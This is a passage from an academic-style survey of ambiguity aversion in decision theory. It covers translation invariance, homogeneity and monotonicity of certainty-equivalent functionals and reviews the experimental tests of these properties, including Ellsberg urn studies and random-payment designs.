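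Fabbri and colleagues note that many other families of cost functions may represent the same preference, so choices do not identify the costs. Not every family gives a continuous I. In one of their examples, a person uses a favourable prior as the benchmark for the entropy penalty only if the act's expected utility under it reaches that of an outside option. Otherwise the person uses even odds. If the favourable prior gives red a probability of 0.6, the outside option is worth 60 and the penalty's parameter is 100, the bet on red is worth 47.7 when its prize is 100 but only about 38.0 when its prize is 99.9. Archimedean continuity rules out such a jump.

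Ozbek gives each certainty-equivalent level v its own capacity. An act's value is the v at which the Choquet formula, using that level's capacity, equals v. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1 and red and black each have a weight of 0.4 + 0.1v. The value of the bet (0.5, 0) then solves v = 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.1v), which gives about 0.211. Adding 0.5 to both payoffs gives (1, 0.5), which is worth about 0.737, an increase of 0.526.

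These weights are easier to measure than Fabbri and colleagues' costs. If a person is indifferent between a sure v and an act that pays v + x when an event happens and v − y when it does not, the event's weight at level v is y/(x + y). Ozbek proves that the preference determines all the capacities uniquely, and that I is translation invariant exactly when the capacities are the same at every level. The model does not distinguish whether a change in the weights comes from the person's perception of ambiguity or from their attitude to it.

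The model still restricts choices at each level. If two equally good acts rank the states in the same order, every mixture of them must be equally good too. The logarithmic rule violates this condition. It assigns (2, 1) and about (2.65, 0.5) the same value, 1.479, but assigns their even mixture 1.486. Its implied weights depend on the spread of the payoffs as well as their level.

### More utility or more money

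In all these models, payoffs rise in units of utility. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Aversion* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2017) instead considers a person who receives more money. Attitudes are decreasing if the person is less ambiguity averse when richer, as measured by comparing certainty equivalents. This comparison requires the person to rank lotteries the same way at both wealth levels. The definition can therefore classify attitudes as increasing, constant or decreasing only for people with constant absolute risk aversion, whose choices among lotteries do not depend on wealth.

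The two approaches agree for risk-neutral people, because an extra dollar then adds the same utility in every state. For a risk-averse person with constant absolute risk aversion, extra money multiplies utility by a factor instead. Let m be wealth in thousands of dollars, and let

u(m) = −2^(1 − m)

Suppose a person's utility is negative and halves in size with each extra $1,000. The person follows the variational rule, with an entropy penalty, a parameter of 1 and an even reference prior, and holds an ambiguous bet that pays $1,000 or nothing. With no other wealth, utility is −1 if the bet pays and −2 if it doesn't, and the bet is worth about $304. With another $1,000, the utilities are −0.5 and −1, and the bet is worth about $357. The same bet at known even odds is worth $415 in both cases, so the cost of ambiguity falls from $111 to $58.

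This person's functional is translation invariant, so their aversion is constant by the utility-based definition, but it is decreasing by the wealth-based one. For risk-averse people, constant aversion in the wealth sense corresponds to I(λa) = λI(a), and decreasing aversion to I(λa) ≥ λI(a) for λ between 0 and 1. The paper calls the second condition superhomogeneous, although Fabbri and colleagues use that name for the opposite inequality. Maxmin aversion is constant in both senses. With a worst probability of 0.4, the maxmin person values the bet at $322 at either wealth.

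The restriction to constant absolute risk aversion is a limitation, because economists often assume that risk aversion falls with wealth. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues handle that case by imposing the same inequalities directly on I. They show that, for a large class of preferences, falling aversion to risk and falling aversion to ambiguity reinforce each other, but observed choices among uncertain investments then reflect both.

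### What a modeller gives up

Assuming both translation invariance and homogeneity lets a modeller estimate a person's ambiguity attitude from bets at one level and scale of payoffs and apply it to all others. But it also rules out any effect of wealth, measured in utility, or of the size of the stakes, whereas Baillon and Placido's experiment found that people often become more tolerant of ambiguity as they become better off.

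Keeping only translation invariance allows caution to vary with the scale of payoffs and is compatible with monotone recursive choice, but it rules out the switch from red to black in Xue's urn. Keeping only homogeneity allows that switch, but the modeller has to choose which consequence counts as zero and give up part of the recursive framework.

Changing attitudes also affect predictions about trade. Rigotti and colleagues show that when the total is the same in every state, people who share a belief have no reason to bet with each other. Fabbri and colleagues show that, under some regularity conditions, this result still holds without quasiconcavity if absolute aversion is decreasing and relative aversion is increasing, at least one of them strictly.

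Decreasing relative aversion does not guarantee the same result. In the counterexample, two identical people start with a sure 0.5 each. Both gain by trading to (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), each worth about 0.512 to its holder. But these people like small ambiguous bets, which is enough to explain the trade. Two people who follow the smooth rule with φ(t) = t + √t and the same weights on priors also have decreasing relative aversion, yet they would not bet with each other. Their preferences are quasiconcave, and they share a supporting prior at every sure payoff.

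## Testing the properties on people's choices

An experimenter testing whether people's functionals have these properties must measure some values of I and pay people so that they have a reason to answer honestly. Both are harder for ambiguous bets than for bets with known odds.

### Measuring certainty equivalents

Experimenters usually measure certainty equivalents with a price list, a series of choices between the same bet and a rising sure amount. Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, used tickets that paid 100 units of an experimental currency if a ball of a given colour came out of an urn. They offered each ticket against sure payments of 2.5, 7.5 and so on up to 97.5. Someone who keeps the ticket up to 37.5 and takes the payment from 42.5 values the ticket at about 40.

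That value is a sum of money, so it also reflects risk aversion. Matching probabilities avoid this problem. The person chooses between the ambiguous bet and a lottery with the same two prizes and a known chance p of the better one, and the list varies p instead of a sum of money. The p at which the person switches does not depend on the utility of sums between the two prizes, so the risk-averse person who valued the bet on red at only $16 would still switch at p = 0.4.

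Baillon and Placido (2019), in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, used price lists for lotteries with known odds, and matching probabilities for ambiguous bets. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, also looked for the known probability of red that makes people indifferent between Ellsberg's bets.

For acts with more than two levels of utility, the experimenter must also either measure the utility of the intermediate sums or replace each of them with a chance of the best prize. Under the second method, the profile (75, 25) means a 75 per cent chance of the prize if the ball is red and a 25 per cent chance if it is black. Both methods assume expected utility over lotteries. For someone who distorts known odds, raising the chance of winning from 75 to 100 per cent may matter more than raising it from 25 to 50.

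### The fewest choices that can refute each property

Most of the properties can fail in one or two observations:

| Property | Observations that refute it |
|---|---|
| Monotone, for money | One choice of a bet over another that pays at least as much in every state |
| Monotone, for lotteries | Two choices: lottery x over y on an event, then y over x on the same event after a change in the payoffs elsewhere |
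| Quasiconcave | Two choices: a over a mixture of a and b, and b over the same mixture |
| Quasiconvex | Two choices: the mixture over a, and the mixture over b |
| Non-empty core | Two matching probabilities, for an event and its complement, that add up to more than 1 |
| Translation invariant | Two values that differ by more or less than the sure amount added |
| Positively homogeneous | Two values whose ratio differs from the ratio of the payoffs |

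The choices in the table have to express strict preferences. Ellsberg's original questions are an example of the two-choice tests. Choosing the known urn twice refutes quasiconvexity, and choosing the unknown urn twice refutes quasiconcavity.

Normalisation is not in the table because it is a choice of units. Strict monotonicity is left out because it differs from ordinary monotonicity only in ruling out exact indifference, and a list with steps of 5 cannot distinguish a gain of 0 from a gain of 1.

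### Paying for one question at random

Most experiments ask several questions and pay for one chosen at random. This saves money but can hide the attitude the experimenter wants to measure. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person is paid for their answer about red or their answer about blue. The toss hedges two bets on the unknown urn, just as tossing a coin to choose a colour would. Someone who treats the whole experiment as a single decision therefore has no reason to choose the known urn.

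*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) reports how often this happens. One bag held a red and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag gave up 20 cents to avoid ambiguity. In the control group, 84 people picked a colour and made one choice, and 50 per cent took the known bag. Another 350 people answered questions about both colours, with one question paid at random. Only 25 to 29 per cent took the known bag for both colours.

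Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse people combined the questions into one decision. Part of the drop could have another cause, because taking the known bag twice is a stricter test than taking it once. A slip or a favourite colour is enough to fail it, and about a third of the people in the two-question treatments took the known bag for only one colour. But random choices would have made all four combinations equally common, and taking the unknown bag twice was clearly the most common.

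The order of events made little difference. When a die selected the question before people chose, 28.7 per cent took the known bag twice, compared with 25.3 per cent when the die was rolled after the draw from the bags. Few people seem to have reasoned that there is no hedge when the die lands first.

A follow-up with 215 people tested whether some choose a colour by imagining a coin toss. The imagined toss should no longer help if the bag is filled after they choose, at least for people who expect the worst from whoever or whatever fills it. Filling the bag afterwards did not noticeably change people's choices.

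Dominiak and Schnedler avoided random payment by paying for every choice, at 10 cents per winning ticket. Subjects could still hedge partially. Each ticket had its own draw, so someone with one ticket on each colour could win twice or not at all, but their expected number of wins was one whatever the urn contained. The experimenters therefore showed the tickets one at a time without announcing how many would follow.

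### How common is ambiguity aversion?

The newest individual-level evidence comes from *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyses an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In each of 50 rounds, 154 people divided a budget among three assets, each paying out in only one of three states. They knew the second state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the first and third. They could remove all the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the first and third assets.

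For each theory, Dembo and colleagues compute the largest share of the budgets at which a person's choices fit. A score of 0.9 means that the person wasted up to 10 per cent of their budget by the standards of that theory. The more permissive theories naturally fit more people:

| Theory | People scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| α-maxmin | 39.6% |
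| Probabilistic sophistication with equal probabilities | 44.8% |
| The better of the previous two for each person | 50.0% |
| Any increasing utility that treats the two unknown states alike and respects the known odds | 68.2% |

The best-fitting values of α cluster just above one half, the value that gives expected utility here, so the average person is mildly ambiguity averse. The α-maxmin model fits better than probabilistic sophistication for 42.9 per cent of people and worse for 44.8 per cent.

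Only 20 of the 154 people made choices that perfectly fit some continuous, increasing utility function. This matters for every property of I, because a certainty equivalent functional requires a consistent ranking. Ambiguity is not the main cause of the inconsistency, since in a matching experiment with 168 people who knew all three probabilities, the scores for consistency and for expected utility were very similar to those under ambiguity.

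In an earlier experiment with students and a large panel of the US population, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019, *Decision Making under Uncertainty: An Experimental Study in Market Settings*) also found that most people's choices fit some utility function but not expected utility. In a summary of the project, they report that maxmin explained nothing that expected utility did not. α-maxmin can explain more than maxmin because it also allows for people who like ambiguity.

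A higher share of people are ambiguity-averse in simple choices between urns. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) reports that Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets reviewed 40 experiments and put this share at slightly more than 50 per cent. In Dominiak and Schnedler's experiment, about 55 per cent valued the known urn more, 9 per cent valued the unknown urn more and 36 per cent were neutral.

*What I Disbelieve* reports aversion in only 6.4 per cent of participants, but it measured how strongly they disbelieved that an event would happen. Someone can disbelieve red and black equally and still refuse to bet on either, so this result does not contradict the choices. It suggests that many people who avoid the unknown urn have consistent beliefs about its contents.

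Attitudes also differ widely between people for reasons that researchers cannot identify. In *Off the Charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2017) found what they call massive unexplained heterogeneity among almost 3,000 people in 30 countries. Researchers can try other classifications using *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026), which contains 4,486 decisions by 246 adults.

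### Monotonicity

The most striking apparent violation involving sure payoffs is the uncertainty effect, which Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu reported in 2006. People sometimes chose a sure option over an uncertain one whose worst outcome was better than the sure option. This would mean that they valued the uncertain option below its lowest payoff, which can't happen with a normalised and monotone functional.

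Ahler and Sood (2023), in *New Evidence on the Uncertainty Effect*, replicated the effect in two larger and more representative surveys. The effect shrank when respondents were told they would get at least the worst outcome. It disappeared when the chances were described as frequencies, or when the prize was money. If people preferred worse outcomes, a clearer description should not change their choices, so these violations look like misunderstandings.

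Violations of monotonicity are harder to explain away when the outcomes are lotteries. Florian Schneider and Martin Schonger ran three studies for *An Experimental Test of the Anscombe–Aumann Monotonicity Axiom*, using their modified Allais problem. They found frequent and systematic violations in the laboratory, and again among online workers when they replaced the artificial source of uncertainty with a natural one. In the third study, they traced the violations largely to the certainty effect, which is the extra appeal of an option with no risk. In their working paper, the most common pattern of choices violated monotonicity both among US online workers and among European students betting on an urn. Careless mistakes would not all go in the same direction, so the violations seem to reflect a preference.

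The order of events is the other source of violations. Oechssler and Roomets (2019), in *Savage vs. Anscombe-Aumann*, asked people to bet on the joint outcome of a fair coin and an ambiguous urn. More than a third made choices that are inconsistent with any preference in the Anscombe–Aumann setting. In that setting, two bets are identical if they give the same chances of winning for each colour, but these people treated such bets differently.

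Yang and Yao (2017), in *Testing ambiguity theories with a mean-preserving design*, let people draw twice from an urn and replace the ball in between. One colour wins on the first draw and the other colour on the second. The expected number of wins is therefore one, whatever the urn contains. If a fraction r of the balls are red, the chance of two wins is r(1 − r), and so is the chance of none. Suppose that two wins have a utility of 100, one win has a utility of 60 and no win has a utility of 0. Then the expected utility is

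100r(1 − r) + 60[1 − 2r(1 − r)] = 60 − 20r(1 − r)

This is 55 for an even urn and higher for every other composition, up to 60 when all the balls have the same colour. A risk-averse person should therefore prefer the unknown urn, which is at least as good as the known even urn whatever it contains. This follows from monotonicity, with the possible compositions as the states. Maxmin, α-maxmin and the smooth rule all predict this preference, but Yang and Yao found a substantial number of violations. The violators may dislike the lack of information itself, or may not have worked out that the two draws offset each other.

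Asking people to reconsider can help separate these explanations. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, people said which axioms they wanted to follow, chose between gambles, and could then revise their axioms or their choices when the two conflicted. Among the violations with a clear interpretation, about 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. The 2026 version of the paper criticises an earlier design for offering revisions only to people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it, which leaves out everyone who never accepted the axiom.

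Those results concern known odds, so they are only indirect evidence about ambiguity, but they bear more directly on the normative question than a count of violations does. If people correct a choice once they notice that it breaks an axiom, they still use the axiom as a guide, whereas if they keep the choice, as some of Ellsberg's respondents did, a defender of the axiom has to argue that they are wrong.

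### Hedging and coin tosses

The easiest test of quasiconcavity uses a complete hedge. In Dominiak and Schnedler's experiment, 53 people valued bets on the two colours in the unknown urn equally. Of these, 35 preferred the known urn, 14 were indifferent between the urns and 4 preferred the unknown urn. If a bet on the known urn counts as a mixture of the two bets on the unknown urn, only the 4 who preferred the unknown urn violated quasiconcavity.

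Dominiak and Schnedler also tested the coin toss that Raiffa had recommended. Their "chameleon" ticket became a bet on yellow if a coin landed heads and a bet on white if it landed tails. A person who dislikes ambiguity and sees the coin as a hedge should value this ticket above a bet on either colour. Only 6 of the 35 ambiguity-averse people did, while 17 valued it the same and 12 valued it less than either bet. With steps of 5, small gains from hedging could go unnoticed, but a maxmin person whose probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.6 would gain 10.

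This undermines the explanation of Schmeidler's axiom as a taste for tossing coins, but it does not directly refute the axiom, which concerns lotteries within each state. It is also hard to reconcile with the random payment results, where about half of the averse people behaved as if a die had protected them. In that experiment the hedge paid 20 cents more than the known bag, and people never had to price the randomisation itself.

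Most theories have trouble explaining why 12 people disliked the coin. Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that they may dislike complexity or the loss of control. Akita and Nakamura's model can also explain their choices if ruling out low probabilities of yellow and ruling out high ones are separate efforts. A bet on either colour then requires only one of these efforts, but a coin toss between the bets requires both, as with the bets on Athens and Beijing.

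Budget experiments cannot settle whether people satisfy quasiconcavity. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem implies that if a finite set of choices from ordinary budgets fits any continuous, increasing utility function, it also fits a concave one. Researchers therefore cannot detect a preference against mixing money payoffs from such data without further assumptions.

Machina's reflection example is a more demanding test because its hedges are incomplete. Olivier L'Haridon and Lætitia Placido tested it on experimental subjects in *Betting on Machina's Reflection Example* (2010). More than 70 per cent violated the separability condition that every Choquet rule satisfies, and random error is unlikely to explain so large a majority. The result is stronger evidence against Choquet rules than against quasiconcavity, the taste for hedging, because the case against quasiconcavity also assumes expected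 utility over lotteries, which many people violate.

### Likelihood, gains and losses

Two-colour urns test only events of moderate likelihood. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, ran two experiments with bets on stock indices and found a fourfold pattern. People were averse to ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses. Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen describe a similar pattern in their 2015 survey of the experimental literature.

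Suppose an urn contains balls of ten colours in unknown proportions. For any one colour, a person's certainty equivalent I is 15 for a bet that pays 100 if that colour is drawn and 80 for a bet that pays 100 if it is not. With equal probabilities the values would be 10 and 90, so the person likes ambiguity for the unlikely gain and dislikes it for the likely one.

If I is translation invariant, the attitudes to losses follow from the attitudes to gains. Losing 100 if a particular colour comes out equals a bet of 100 against that colour minus a sure 100, so its value is 80 − 100 = −20, below the neutral −10. Losing 100 unless that colour comes out is worth 15 − 100 = −85, above the neutral −90. These are the two attitudes to losses in the fourfold pattern, so the pattern is not evidence against translation invariance.

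Valuing each of the ten bets at 15 is evidence against quasiconcavity, because an equal mixture of them pays a sure 10 only. The core is also empty, because no prior can give each of the ten colours a probability of at least 0.15.

Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, confirm the failure for very unlikely events without assuming a particular model or set of beliefs. Their subjects overweighted such events, and gave them more weight in isolation than as part of a larger event. If v is the capacity, A the unlikely event and B an event disjoint from A, then v(A) exceeds v(A or B) − v(B), which a convex capacity rules out.

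Quasiconcavity is therefore a poor description of people who bet on rare events. It still has some force as a norm, because someone who bought the ten bets one at a time for 15 each, without considering the bets they already held, would pay 150 for a sure 100.

Translation invariance can fail when people value gains and losses of the same likelihood. If the bet on red from Ellsberg's urn is worth 40, translation invariance requires that losing 100 when the ball is black be worth −60. A person who is ambiguity averse for gains but neutral for losses would value it at −50. Baillon and Placido note that Trautmann and Wakker found violations of this kind, which occur because ambiguity attitudes change between gains and losses.

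### The level and scale of payoffs

Baillon and Placido tested both invariance properties by adding and removing balls of known colours. Their basic urn held 5 red balls, 5 black balls and 10 balls that were yellow or green in unknown proportion, with at least one of each. The prize was €30. Letting red win as well as yellow adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning, whatever the number of yellow balls. Removing the red and black balls doubles the chance of drawing yellow.

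A maxmin person who thinks there are between 3 and 7 yellow balls values the bet on yellow at 15, the bet on yellow or red at 40, and the bet on yellow, red or black at 65. Once the known balls are removed, they value the bet on yellow at 30. Someone with decreasing absolute aversion might instead value the bet on yellow at 15 and the bet on yellow, red or black at 70. With an even split of yellow and green, the fair values of these two bets would be 25 and 75, so ambiguity lowers this person's valuation by 10 for the bet on yellow but only 5 for the bet on yellow, red or black.

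Constant absolute aversion described about 40 per cent of the subjects reasonably well, and a very similar share showed decreasing absolute aversion. Almost half showed decreasing relative aversion. Overall, the results favoured decreasing aversion, both absolute and relative. Constant absolute aversion would mispredict most subjects unless one accepts errors of up to 10 per cent.

Under any maxmin or variational rule, doubling every payoff at most doubles the value, so no such rule fits someone who values the bet on yellow at 15 with the known balls in the urn and at 35 without them. Other quasiconcave rules, such as the smooth rule with φ(t) = t + √t, allow decreasing relative aversion.

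Errors in measuring matching probabilities would make some people's aversion appear to increase and others' appear to decrease, so they do not easily explain the overall tilt. Distorted perception of known odds is a more serious alternative explanation, because the test adds known chances of winning. Baillon and Placido reduced this risk by guaranteeing at least one yellow and one green ball, so no bet could become certain to win or lose.

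König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann (2023), in *A Test of (Weak) Certainty Independence*, reach a similar conclusion by testing the axioms directly. Certainty independence requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with the same sure payoff, and its weak version implies translation invariance. They found that people's choices conflicted with both axioms, and they call for models in which ambiguity attitude depends on the chances of winning.

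The ten-colour urn can illustrate such an attitude. A person might prefer a bet of 20 on one colour to a sure 2, but prefer a sure 82 to the same bet with 80 added to every payoff. They like ambiguity when they will probably lose and dislike it when they will probably win. A Choquet rule can overweight an unlikely colour, but it must give that colour the same weight in both comparisons, so it cannot reproduce the reversal.

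Ozbek cites further experiments in which ambiguity attitudes vary with the size of the stakes, and cautions that these findings may not share one mechanism. Translation invariance and homogeneity approximately describe some people's choices but not others'. The experiments provide less evidence on whether choices should satisfy translation invariance, because the main justification for that norm is consistency in choices over time, which bets settled within an hour do not test.
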